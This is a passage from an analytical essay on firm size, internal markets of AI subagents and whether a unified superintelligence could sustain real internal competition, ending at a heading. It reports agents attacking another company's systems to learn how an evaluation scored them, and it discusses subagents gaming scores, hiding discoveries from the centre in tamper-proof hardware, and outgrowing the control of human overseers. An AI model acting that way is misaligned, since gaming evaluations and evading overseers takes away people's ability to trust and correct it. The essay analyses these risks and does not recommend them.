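| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |

All six models underestimated their token use. Only two, both versions of Claude, predicted success better than someone who assumed the average success rate for every bug.

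Errors like these decide who gets the work. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the lowest price b at which each model would expect to break even if it had to pay $2 for every failure:

b = (c + 2(1 − p))/p

Here c is the predicted cost and p is the predicted chance of success. If c is $0.10, a model that predicts a 90% chance can bid about $0.33, but one that predicts 60% has to bid $1.50. The buyer's maximum price was a random amount up to $1, so the second model would never get the job, even if it was actually good at the task.

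GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of these simulated auctions and Gemini won 84.6%, although they had fixed the same share of bugs. GPT-5.2 made $0.006 per task, but would have made $0.385 if it had predicted perfectly which bugs it could fix. Gemini made $0.303 out of a possible $0.391. Overconfidence probably lost less money than underconfidence because most of the bugs were fixable. Giving the models their past record improved their predictions but hardly changed their average profits.

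Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models competed for 50 of the bugs. If the winner failed, a different model got a second attempt. The market fixed 29 bugs, while GPT-5.2 fixed 24 when it made all the attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a rerun, the market fixed only 23, and a central manager that assigned bugs to the same six models fixed 27.

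The two runs of the same market differed by six bugs fixed, which is more than the gap between the market and either alternative, so the experiment can't show which arrangement is better. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that any gain over GPT-5.2 came mainly from having several different models, not from the bidding. Better tools mattered more than the mix of models or the bidding. GPT-5.2 fixed 37 of the 50 bugs on its own when it could run tests and revise its work.

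Newer models have replaced all six and may be better at judging themselves. But a market of subagents that can't judge themselves gives its owner little new information.

### A market against a central manager

Krishnan later compared the three arrangements on a wider range of work in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. It used 15 hand-written tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis (combining material and weighing trade-offs). In the first arrangement, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a central manager divided each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result. In the third, three models bid for the whole task, and if the first one failed, another could try.

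| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Reasoning tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |
| One model | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Central manager | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |

The manager cost about four times as much as the market and did worse overall. It did best on a coding task that split cleanly into parts, where one worker could tidy up the input checks while another handled discounts. The single model was the best at two of the five coding tasks and tied for best at a third, which Krishnan attributes to the need to consider a whole program at once. The market was the best at only one coding task, and in four of its 15 coding runs it didn't assign the job to any model. In synthesis, Krishnan found that the market had an advantage over the manager but gave no scores.

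If all 15 tasks count equally, these averages imply that the single model scored about 8.3 on the ten coding and synthesis tasks, the manager about 7.5 and the market about 7.3. The market's good overall score therefore came from the reasoning tasks, and largely from one probability problem that only the market answered correctly.

Krishnan acknowledges that the sample is small and thinks the market did well at reasoning because another model could try again after a failure. That seems right, but a system could pass a failed task to a different model without using prices.

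### Rules that nobody had a reason to break

The designers of these markets fixed the rules in code and had no reason to break them. A subagent that earned 40 kept it, because nobody at the centre had another use for the money. Horvat's council cancelled the computer centre's bonus when it became expensive, but a designer loses nothing when a subagent's balance grows. The tests therefore show that internal markets can allocate work and credit, but not that a powerful centre would leave such markets alone or that a superintelligence could commit itself to doing so.

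Qi and colleagues did intervene between runs, trying several bidding rules and keeping the one that worked best. Their subagents couldn't become wary of the next change because they knew nothing about earlier versions of the market, and their fixed bids left them no way to respond anyway. Gemp and colleagues object that such subagents aren't really economic actors, since they don't adjust their behavior to earn more. Gemp's own subagents do adjust their bids, but each considers only its profit on the current trade. Williamson's problem requires a manager who can look further ahead and foresee a broken promise.

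John reports that Chloe Huangyuan Su, who co-created Economy of Minds, wants future agents to work out which rules help them collaborate and to propose new ones. Such an experiment could begin to test what happens when traders know the rules may change.

Most of the experiments used tasks with answers that a program could check, which gave the subagents an external test, meaning a measure of success that the central decision-maker does not set and cannot alter. The market in *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) comes closer to the problem of broken promises because buyers judged the work themselves. In it, 25 AI agents hired one another, and after seeing the finished work, the buyer could pay the full agreed price or as little as half of it.

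Buyers underpaid for 14% of the objectively adequate work. Trade still produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after computing costs, as when agents did their own work. Agents with a record of paying in full tended to end up richer. This fits the models of repeated promises, but the more capable AI models may have been better both at judging work and at making money. Telling the agents to be honest didn't reliably reduce underpayment.

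Liu and colleagues also tried replacing poor agents with copies of rich ones six times as fast. The quality of the work fell and the agents ended up poorer. Qi's markets had depended on replacing failures, so faster replacement may do more harm than good beyond some point. This may be because a promise of future business is worth little to an agent that will soon be gone. Unlike the owner in Riordan's model, however, the buyers in this market were ordinary traders who could not alter a seller's accounts.

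## Whether AI removes the limits on firm size

Many of the reasons economists give for limits on firm size are facts about people. For example, a division manager knows things that head office doesn't, and makes less effort if head office may take the reward. If AI systems did both the work and the managing, some of these reasons might disappear. Some economists therefore expect much larger firms. Others expect firms to break up, because AI could also make dealing with outsiders cheaper.

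### Knowledge that stays on the spot

Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning seems to count against giant firms too. In a 1945 essay, he pointed out that many economic decisions depend on knowledge of particular places and moments. A shipper may know that a vehicle is about to travel half empty, or a merchant may know of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people often can't put it into words, so they can't send all of it to one planner. Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

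But this doesn't explain why those people should work in separate firms. A cafe chain's head office can let each manager choose the menu, as Williamson said in reply to Frank Knight. Hayek's argument limits the size of firms only if ownership affects what the managers do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) supply this missing step in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* by combining Hayek's argument with Grossman and Hart's model of ownership.

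### Who should own the cafes?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has two managers, who might each run a cafe, and a headquarters that can coordinate them. Either headquarters owns both cafes, or each manager owns one. Each manager can make an investment that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters can invest too. The three then bargain over the profits.

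To work out what each party gets, imagine the three joining the business one at a time, in every possible order. Each receives the average of what they add when they join. The managers can't work together without headquarters, so there are three cases for each manager:

- In three of the six orders, the manager joins before headquarters and adds only what he or she can earn alone.
- In one order, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager does.
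- In two orders, the manager joins last and completes the group.

Let v be the value that one more unit of a manager's investment creates when the manager works with headquarters and has one cafe. Having both cafes under joint direction multiplies this value by λ, the gain from coordination. A manager who owns a cafe but works alone can realise only a share α of v. The manager's return on each unit of investment is then

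R + λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafes, and

R + v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one.

R is the manager's share when all three cooperate, which is the same in both cases. Managers therefore invest more under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6, so coordination has to raise the value of the managers' investments by more than 60%. Suppose v is $60. On top of R, a manager who owns a cafe gets $10 + $6 = $16. A manager whose cafe belongs to headquarters gets $15 if λ is 1.5, but $20 if λ is 2.

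Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafes. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can be better even when λ is below 1.6 if headquarters' investment matters enough.

The managers in this model benefit from coordination because headquarters still has to bargain with them. In Williamson's argument, the owner could take that benefit from them by altering the accounts. If headquarters could do that in this model, the managers would invest less than the formula implies, and central ownership would be less attractive.

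### When knowledge can be copied

Now suppose, as Hayek did, that only the manager of each cafe knows how to run it. If headquarters and the first manager reached a deal without the second, the second cafe would be useless to them. The coordination gain λ therefore does not affect the comparison. If v is $60, a manager gets $10 on top of R if headquarters owns the cafe and $16 if the manager owns it. Headquarters has the same incentive to invest either way, so separate ownership is better however large λ is.

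AI could change this by making the knowledge transferable. Headquarters might learn from sales records what a local manager once learned from talking to customers. It could then own the knowledge as well as the cafes, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α would apply again.

*Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) explains why AI's own skills are especially easy to transfer. In 1985, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita couldn't get a home bread-making machine to bake evenly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer there, spent months apprenticed to a hotel baker, and the team needed another year to build the baker's kneading motion into the machine. An AI system may be no better than a baker at explaining what it knows, but anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy the skill without an explanation.

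Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could also be copied from headquarters to the cafes, which might make separate ownership practical where it wasn't before. They still expect central ownership to be more attractive when the cafes depend heavily on each other.

Headquarters also has to be able to use everything it learns. If there are N cafes and it can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

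λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafes and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.49 if headquarters can handle five of them, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI that can process more information at once therefore makes central ownership more attractive.

Chatterji and colleagues say that, in the extreme case, an AI planner that knows everything could make both markets and firms unnecessary. But they add that dividing scarce resources among people with different wants is a very hard computing problem, even for a highly advanced system.

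The firm Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe grows without solving Williamson's problem. Headquarters takes over decisions that used to depend on the cafes' managers, rather than promising to leave the cafes alone and keeping that promise. It therefore has less need for the kind of effort that independence encourages.

### Early evidence of centralisation

Some American retailers centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers, not store managers, decided what each store would stock.

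Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the share of retail sales going to the four largest firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the American private sector, the same measure has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invested heavily in information technology also grew, mainly in sales rather than staff.

These trends fit the model, but they could have other causes, including a boom in acquisitions funded by private equity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that past trends may not predict the effects of much more powerful AI. Growth of this kind is still far from one firm absorbing the economy.

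They list several forces that could keep decisions decentralised. AI may handle rare situations badly because it has little data on them, though they expect this weakness to shrink. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to act without waiting for instructions. The law may require a human doctor or pilot to make some decisions, and people may prefer a human judge even when the law doesn't require one.

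These are good reasons to delegate decisions, but most don't require separate firms. A Mars rover can make its own decisions while one space agency owns the whole fleet. Two other forces on their list bear more directly on ownership. Competition law can block mergers, and AI systems, like people, can't write complete contracts because they can't foresee everything that might happen. Separate AI agents may therefore need control of their own assets to deal with surprises.

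### A firm staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a more radical change. In his example, Google has a million copies of its best engineers, and copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. A central copy sends out specialised versions of itself and absorbs what they learn. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly described how such firms would work.

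Patel claims this firm would have no conflict between employee and employer, because its workers would pursue only the company's profits. If so, many of the costs that limit human firms would disappear. A manager who wanted only what was best for the firm would look after the machines without an inspector. Divisions would have no reason to lobby. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a manager with a bad project would never propose it.

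Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, similarly suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. People communicate slowly and mostly dislike work, while designers could in principle give AI agents goals that leave them no reason to shirk. But Hadfield and Koh warn that developers can't be sure what goals an AI system has actually learned. Describing the right goal is like trying to write a complete contract, and the description always has gaps.

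Patel's firm therefore depends on someone having solved this problem. Thousands of copies might agree perfectly with each other and still pursue something other than the owner's profits. Patel does expect one conflict to get worse, the one between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways in which such firms could grow. A firm can use the data an AI agent produces on the job to improve the next version, and then give every copy the improvement. Skills learned in one industry may also be useful in another. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which a few large firms that operate in many industries can suddenly replace many specialised ones once it becomes cheaper for a firm to maintain unrelated capabilities. Even then, there would be more than one firm, and they could still compete with each other.

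Relying on copies is also risky because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten managers has a 10% chance of misjudging a new product. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong in only one case in ten billion, but ten identical copies with the same information will all be wrong in one case in ten. Splitting up the firm wouldn't help if the new firms all used the same AI model.

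AI might also make promises easier to believe. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents may be able to read each other's program code before making a deal. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. An AI owner with readable code could perhaps prove that it would not take a division's earnings. But two independent firms could use the same method to prove that they would not hold each other up, which would remove one of the main reasons to merge.

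### Why a giant firm needs an outside test

Patel doubts that one firm would inevitably take over the economy, based on an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen compares the quick measures a company uses for planning with the slow test of whether it makes a profit or goes bankrupt. A quick measure, such as the number of daily users, gives managers plenty of information but may mislead them. Bankruptcy gives very little information, because it doesn't show which of a firm's millions of decisions were to blame. But it is an external test, so managers can't pass it by changing how they measure success.

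Branwen's example of how the two can work together is a set of AI players that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in teams. Within each match, the players learned quickly by earning points for useful actions. But a player could collect points while its team lost. A slower process therefore compared 30 players by the matches they won, replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones, and adjusted how much each kind of point counted in a player's learning.

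Competition with other firms tests the estimates a firm uses in its internal planning. Suppose a planning system overestimates the value of automated warehouses by 30%. If ten firms use different planning systems, the firms that make this mistake will lose money to the others. If one firm owns everything, it can build the warehouses everywhere, cover the losses with profits from other divisions, and judge the result using the same faulty estimate.

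Ludwig von Mises had made a related argument in 1920. He said that without private ownership there could be no market prices for machines and other capital goods, so a planner couldn't know how best to use them. A single giant firm would still get some outside information when a badly built warehouse collapsed or customers left goods on the shelf, but neither event would show that a rival could have delivered the same goods for less.

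Branwen's argument is a good reason to expect a single giant firm to make large mistakes. It is less clear what would stop such a firm from forming, because better planning could help it take over its rivals long before its mistakes did it serious harm. Branwen notes that a company as large as Sears can take decades to die. The argument also doesn't establish how many independent firms an economy needs, and three giant firms might be enough.

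AI could make competition between firms a more powerful test of ways to run a company. Branwen points out that human firms differ and sometimes fail, but even the best can't copy themselves, so good methods spread slowly. Patel expects AI firms to be able to copy themselves. Investors could then replace a failed firm with a version of a successful one, but if they all chose the same version, competition would no longer compare different methods.

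### Forecasts that firms will break up

Coase compared the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of using the market, and AI could lower both. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents might find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027, and bargain with many owners at once.

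They expect large changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't predict that firms will shrink. They also warn that cheap AI agents can create new problems in markets. For example, employers may receive so many AI-written applications that it becomes harder to choose among them.

The earlier example based on Coase's rule shows why the direction is uncertain. Its original figures are in the first row.

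| Effect of AI | Market cost | First internal transaction | Increase for each further one | Transactions the firm takes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $4 | $2 | 3, breaking even on the 4th |
| Halves internal costs | $10 | $2 | $1 | 8, breaking even on the 9th |
| Halves market costs | $5 | $4 | $2 | 1 |
| Halves both | $5 | $2 | $1 | 3, breaking even on the 4th |
| Stops internal costs from rising | $10 | $4 | $0 | All of them |

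People who forecast larger firms assume that AI will cut internal costs by more than market costs, and those who forecast smaller firms assume the opposite. A single giant firm would emerge only if internal costs fell and also stopped rising with size, or at least stayed below the cost of using the market however large the firm became. Patel's firm of like-minded copies might meet this condition, but Branwen gives reason to think that the cost of undetected mistakes would keep growing.

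*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) makes the most detailed case for smaller firms. Linking each of 20 suppliers separately to all the others requires maintaining 190 connections, but only 20 if they all use one shared standard. AI agents can build and repair these connections, so a small company could combine the work of many specialised suppliers without employing them.

Klein and Wieczorek's argument depends on how much checking the work needs. If each supplier's part can be tested separately, a job with ten suppliers needs about ten tests. If every part has to be consistent with every other part, the job needs 45 comparisons. They therefore don't expect this arrangement to work for tasks such as keeping a bank's central accounts.

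They accept that AI will also make large firms easier to manage. They expect firms to grow in fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics, but to break up in fast-changing fields such as law and medicine, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over hundreds of clients.

Williamson's reply about economies of scale applies here too, since a large firm could buy the specialist and let it keep its other clients. Klein and Wieczorek also argue that buyers can quickly replace a bad outside supplier, while office politics and past spending protect a bad internal team. This is a better argument for separate firms, but it depends on the human problems that Patel expects AI to remove.

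*Going Headless?* (2026) makes a similar forecast for companies that sell complete AI products to professions such as accounting and law. Customers used to buy the whole package because connecting separate tools was expensive. If AI agents can connect the tools cheaply, customers will pay only for the parts that remain hard to combine.

Klein and Wieczorek describe several ways large firms could return. Whoever controls the shared standard might start charging everyone to use it. Liability for AI agents' costly mistakes may also become concentrated in a few firms. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that one firm may do a task while another holds the records needed to defend the result. Cheap contracts therefore may not settle who is responsible for the work. Klein and Wieczorek haven't tested their forecast against data on firm sizes, and they founded a company that builds infrastructure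 for this kind of business.

### What has happened to legal work

Law is a useful test because companies can easily choose between hiring their own lawyers and paying an outside firm. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, begin with a simple rule. If a company's own legal team has a fixed yearly cost F and a cost c per job, and an outside firm charges p per job, the company should do the work itself when it has more than

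F/(p − c)

jobs a year. If F is $200,000, c is $600 and p is $1,000, the threshold is 500 jobs. If AI halves only the company's own costs, the threshold falls to about 143, so more companies will do the work themselves. But if the outside firm halves its price too, the threshold goes back to 500.

So far, companies don't seem to have moved much legal work between their own lawyers and outside firms. About 29.0% of privately employed American lawyers worked outside the legal services industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019. Zhang and colleagues found no clear increase in companies' hiring of in-house lawyers after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

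Other changes in legal services were clearer. In 2025, demand grew faster at cheaper law firms than at the largest ones. The largest firms' revenue still rose 13%, although their billable hours hardly changed. More people also went to court without a lawyer. In federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with at least one self-represented party reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades.

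These figures don't rule out a change inside companies, because AI could let their existing lawyers do more work. The employment data also end in 2024. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that produces tests of legal AI, suggest that AI may not yet be reliable enough to shift complex work. In October 2026, the best model in one evaluation fully completed only about a quarter of its legal tasks.

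## Whether one superintelligence could host real internal competition

A giant firm staffed by AI copies might still have a few rivals to expose its mistakes, but a unified superintelligence, whose parts all answer to a single final decision-maker, might have none. It could try to make up for this by making its own subagents compete. The decision-maker would then face Williamson's puzzle, because it would be trying to copy a market inside the superintelligence and step in only when doing so would help.

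Almost nobody has written about this case directly, so any answer has to rely on results about firms, governments and small computer markets. Some of those results may not carry over to a system that doesn't exist yet.

### What the competition would be for

Competition between firms makes people work harder and shows which products and methods work. Most answers to Williamson's puzzle are about effort. For example, a manager won't look for savings that head office may take. But a superintelligence whose parts all worked as hard as they could might still not know which of several approaches to a problem was best.

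Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, drew this distinction in an early proposal for markets inside computers. Programs would buy processor time and memory, charge each other for services and pass on their costs to whoever used them. An auction would allocate processor time, and a program that could no longer pay rent would lose its place in memory. Following Hayek, they thought prices were mainly useful for guiding choices, and said the aim was "not to make software sweat".

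One of their examples is a program that has to decide whether to store a result or recompute it each time. Suppose computing it costs 2, and other programs request it five times an hour. Storing the result saves 10 an hour, so the program should keep it as long as the memory rents for less than 10 an hour. If more urgent demand from other programs raises the rent to 12, it should delete the result. The program can make this choice without information about why the rent rose or any desire to get rich.

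For very small transactions, the accounting uses more resources than it saves. Miller and Drexler therefore expected small programs to combine into something like firms, with central direction inside each one and trade between them. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, would divide an AI system into modules that compete for computing resources, and uses Coase's rule to set their boundaries. Each module would grow until coordinating one more part inside it takes as many resources as letting that part compete. Chai settles on five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. A designer who has to set how each pair of modules affects each other would have 10 pairs to consider with five modules and 1,225 with fifty.

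Chai doesn't measure the costs on either side, so Crémer's complaint that Coase gave too little guidance applies here too. The rule also determines only how large the modules should be, and doesn't show that the centre would leave them alone.

A superintelligence could set up internal competition in at least three ways. Its subagents could be copies that share one goal, they could each have their own reward, or they could own budgets that the centre can't interfere with.

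### Copies that share one goal

Copying is the obvious way to get many subagents. *AGIs as collectives* predicts that developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things humans can) will have strong incentives to copy a trained system many times and let the copies share what they learn. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that such copies could run much larger parts of the economy than today's companies do, because coordinating them would take so little effort. The copies wouldn't need a precisely defined goal, as long as they all reliably served the same person.

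Like the workers in Patel's imagined firm, these copies would need no reward for effort and have no reason to lobby or hide failing projects.

The centre's promises matter less too. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can get worse results by always choosing the best policy for the current situation, even if everyone agrees on what society should aim for. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, it would be better if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but people build there because they know that once they do, the government's best response will be to protect them with dams.

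Suppose building on the plain saves the owners 10, a dam costs the public 30, and floods would cause 50 in damage without the dam. Once the houses are there, the government builds the dam, and society ends up 20 worse off than if everyone had built elsewhere. But the owners build there only because someone else pays for the dam. If their goal were to maximize total value, they would take the dam's cost into account and build elsewhere.

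The same point appears in Kydland and Prescott's mathematics. Let x be what people do first, π the later policy they expect, and S the total value. A government that waits and then picks the best π ignores the effect of π on x, and this matters by the amount

(∂x/∂π) × (dS/dx).

Waiting does no harm only if one of these factors is zero. Kydland and Prescott don't discuss agents who share the government's goal, but for such agents dS/dx is zero, because they choose x to maximize S, and at the maximum a small change in x makes no difference to S. Crémer's benevolent owner did worse with better information because the managers cared about keeping their jobs, and a copy without that concern would keep trying.

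Even identical subagents can have conflicting interests, however. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households. Each household may want to pay less tax and have the others pay instead. In the same way, two copies of a program are rivals if each wants more computing time for itself.

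Copies that do share a goal can still share mistakes, like the ten identical managers in the earlier example.

The centre could make this worse by scoring its subagents. Suppose there are 100 slightly different copies, and 20 of them favour an approach that the centre wrongly thinks is poor. After each round, the centre deletes half of the approach's supporters and fills the empty places with copies of the remaining subagents. The supporters fall from 20% to about 11% after one round, 6% after two and 3% after three. Almost all the subagents then agree with the centre, even though it has learned nothing about the approach. I infer this from how selection works, and I know of no study that has tested it on a very capable AI system.

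A sensible centre could order some copies to try approaches that it expects to fail. Copies may be better at this than human researchers, who can damage their careers by working on something unlikely to succeed. Suppose the centre's favourite approach has a 70% chance of success and another has an independent 20% chance. If all the copies try the favourite and make the same mistakes, the chance of success stays at 70%. Assigning a few to the other approach raises it to 76%. But the centre can assign only approaches that one of its parts has thought of, and it must be able to recognise a success.

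*Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* suggests that AI minds may not need contracts, because they could split, merge and share skills directly. One commenter wondered whether this would still work once AI systems learn continually. If copies learn from different work, their weights may drift apart until a part taken from one copy no longer works in another. Easy sharing also doesn't determine what each copy should try, because a copy has to discover something before it can share it.

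### Subagents with rewards of their own

The centre could get more variety by rewarding each subagent for its own results. Subagents with different rewards might pursue different ideas, and those that did badly would lose computing time to those that did better. The small markets that Baum and Durdanovic built worked roughly like this. But if the subagents were more capable, many of the problems that firms have could return.

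A program doesn't get tired, so a subagent's effort is the computing time it spends on one task and can't spend on another. If a subagent expects the centre to take the reward for a long and useful search, it will spend the time on something else, much as Williamson's manager would. Subagents in existing markets mostly don't look that far ahead, but those of a superintelligence presumably could.

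Subagents may also find it easier to influence their scores than to improve their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an incident at OpenAI, found that agents attacked another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them. Subagents whose budgets depended on a score would have a similar reason to study the scorer.

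A superintelligent centre might see through exaggerated reports, but that wouldn't necessarily stop them. In Powell's model, managers keep lobbying even when it fools nobody, because anyone who stopped would look worse than the rest.

Chai hopes to discourage bad behaviour by penalising it. Suppose a module takes a shortcut and helps make up a plausible answer. The knowledge module detects that the answer contradicts its records and penalises the first module, which gets fewer resources in later rounds. Nobody outside the system has to judge the answer. But this seems to work only if the records cover the question, since a false claim about anything else wouldn't contradict them.

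Chai acknowledges that the modules might also settle into giving bland, noncommittal answers, which use few resources and draw no penalties. Chai also suggests guaranteeing each module a minimum share of resources, such as 5%. With five modules, that would leave 75% to compete for. The minimum could preserve an unpopular approach, but it would also act as a soft budget constraint, because a module that did nothing useful would still get its 5%.

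The ability to copy skills creates another problem, similar to one Kydland and Prescott describe in patent policy. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone make it, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent. Patent law therefore sets a period of protection in advance, balancing the incentive to invent against the harm of a temporary monopoly.

Suppose a subagent can find a better method by spending 30 on computing. If it alone can use the method, it earns 10 a round. If the centre copies the method to every subagent, total output rises by 20 a round, but the finder earns nothing from it. The centre could promise the finder four rounds of exclusive use before copying the method. The finder would then earn 40, which is 10 more than it spent. Over 100 rounds, copying the method would add 1,920 to output in the remaining 96 rounds, compared with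 2,000 if the centre copied it immediately.

Once the method exists, however, the centre gains 80 by breaking the promise, and a subagent that expects this won't search. The centre could instead copy the method immediately and pay the finder a prize of 40, but then it would be tempted to keep the 40. The easier a skill is to copy, the more the centre gains by copying it at once. AI skills are easier to copy than those of human workers, which makes the original promise harder to believe.

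The centre could avoid the problem by making all the subagents care about total value. They would then be much like the copies with a shared goal, and the centre would lose whatever variety the separate rewards had produced.

### Subagents with budgets the centre can't touch

The centre might instead give each subagent computing resources that nobody could take away. Miller and Drexler proposed the technical basis for such a system. One program couldn't read or alter another's contents, and it would need the other's consent to take over its processor time or memory. A program could contact another only if it had created that program, received access when it was created, or got access from a program that already had it. Software can make rules like these impossible to break, whereas human law can only punish people who break them.

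If the rules also bound the centre, subagents could count on keeping what they earned. The subagent that found a better method could charge the others for using it and recover its 30. An approach the centre considered hopeless could survive as long as its supporters had money or customers. This is probably the greatest advantage of protected budgets for discovering what works. But the supporters might be wrong, and the centre couldn't stop them from wasting their budget.

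The subagents would gain little by lobbying the centre, but they would have to bargain with each other. If only one of them could provide an essential service, it could demand a high price from the rest. Gemp and colleagues found that whole chains of trade can collapse when each step has only one bidder. The centre also couldn't move computing time to an urgent problem unless some subagents agreed to sell theirs.

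The table compares the three designs. Its entries are inferences from the economic models and the small experiments, because nobody has built any of these systems at the scale of a superintelligence.

| | Copies with one goal | Subagents with their own rewards | Subagents with protected budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened incentives | Gone, if they really share the goal | Remain, if the centre can change rewards later | Mostly gone |
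| Bureaucratic costs | No reason to lobby, but reporting and checking still take time | Lobbying and gaming of scores | Little lobbying of the centre, but bargaining and hold-up among subagents |
| Weak commitment | Does little harm to effort | Remains | Gone, if the protection works |
| Discovering what works | Shared errors, and the centre may select for agreement | More variety, but aimed at the centre's score | Most variety, because unpopular ideas can survive |

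### If the centre can take independence back

Protected budgets help only if they are protected from the centre, and Miller and Drexler explain why this is difficult. An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, can enforce rules that protect those programs from each other, but a program running below the interpreter can ignore those rules. In a unified superintelligence, the centre would presumably control the lowest level.

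This leads to a dilemma. If the centre can revoke its subagents' independence, subagents with goals of their own will expect it to do so when enough is at stake, so they won't behave like independent firms. Crémer made the same point about owners of firms, who can't copy a market because they stay "in the game" after signing the contract. If the centre can't revoke that independence, it no longer has final authority over part of the system. The system is then no longer fully unified and is more like several AI systems that trade with each other.

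The dilemma doesn't affect copies that share a goal, because they would work just as hard either way. It is also not strict, because independence comes in degrees. Suppose the centre would have to spend 200 to break into a subagent's budget. If there is usually only 50 worth taking, the centre will leave it alone, and the subagent can plan on that. But if the subagent discovers something worth 500, the centre will break in. Subagents therefore have good reason to make small discoveries but little reason to make the large ones a superintelligence would most want.

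The centre could also permanently give up control over only a small part of itself, such as 5% of its computing power. The superintelligence would still be unified for most purposes, just as a country with an independent central bank is still one country, but its internal market would be small. Successful subagents might also grow until they could challenge the centre, which is a good reason for it not to give up control over them at all.

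Humans may not want parts of an AI system to be beyond anyone's control either. Chai wants human designers to keep the power to choose the modules and adjust how they affect each other. The designers would also watch for warning signs, such as a module that takes a growing share of resources without doing better work, and could then change the rules or redraw the modules. Chai thinks this oversight will always be necessary. Subagents that could foresee these changes would have the same reason for caution as Williamson's managers. Making an internal market more like a real one may therefore make the AI system harder to correct.

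### Code, hardware and reputation

The centre might try to bind itself by adding a rule to its code that forbids it to change the subagents' budgets. But something has to enforce the rule, and if the enforcer is another part of the centre, it may have the same reasons to make an exception. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) makes a similar argument about governments that sign contracts with their central banks to prevent inflation. Governments that would like some inflation may not enforce these contracts, so the contracts "merely relocate" the temptation.

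Hadfield and Koh suggested that AI agents could read each other's code before making a deal. This is harder to rely on inside a single system, because a subagent would have to inspect the centre's code on hardware the centre controls, and the centre could show it false code.

Separate hardware might be more convincing. Miller and Drexler describe an "opaque box" that contains a processor, memory, a battery and sensors. If the sensors detect a break-in, the box wipes its memory, including the key to the encrypted data it keeps outside. They wanted such boxes to let people run software they couldn't copy. A subagent in one could likewise keep a discovery from the centre. The centre could still shut the subagent down by destroying the box, but it would lose the discovery too, so it would have less to gain.

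The box has to withstand attacks from a superintelligence, which is hard for any hardware, especially if the superintelligence designed it. If the box keeps the centre out, the dilemma returns, because the centre no longer controls whatever is inside.

The centre could also rely on its reputation. It might be very patient and deal with the same subagents millions of times, which should make its promises easier to believe. But the earlier model of repeated promises assumes that the manager remembers a broken promise and never makes the effort again. A superintelligence could erase a subagent's memory of the broken promise or replace the subagent with an earlier copy.

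Let q be the chance that a broken promise is remembered and punished. The centre keeps its promise of a bonus b if

b ≤ qδ(S − b)/(1 − δ).

With a saving S of 100 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the largest credible bonus is 90 when q is 1, about 64 when q is 0.2, and about 31 when q is 0.05. A bonus of 31 wouldn't cover work that costs the subagent 40, so the subagent would do nothing. The centre could keep records of its promises where it couldn't alter them, but it would then need another way to bind itself.

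Miller and Drexler suggested that new programs without a reputation could deposit money as a guarantee of good work. Both sides would have to trust a third party to hold the money and judge the work. In a unified superintelligence, any such third party would answer to the centre.

### Tests the centre can't alter

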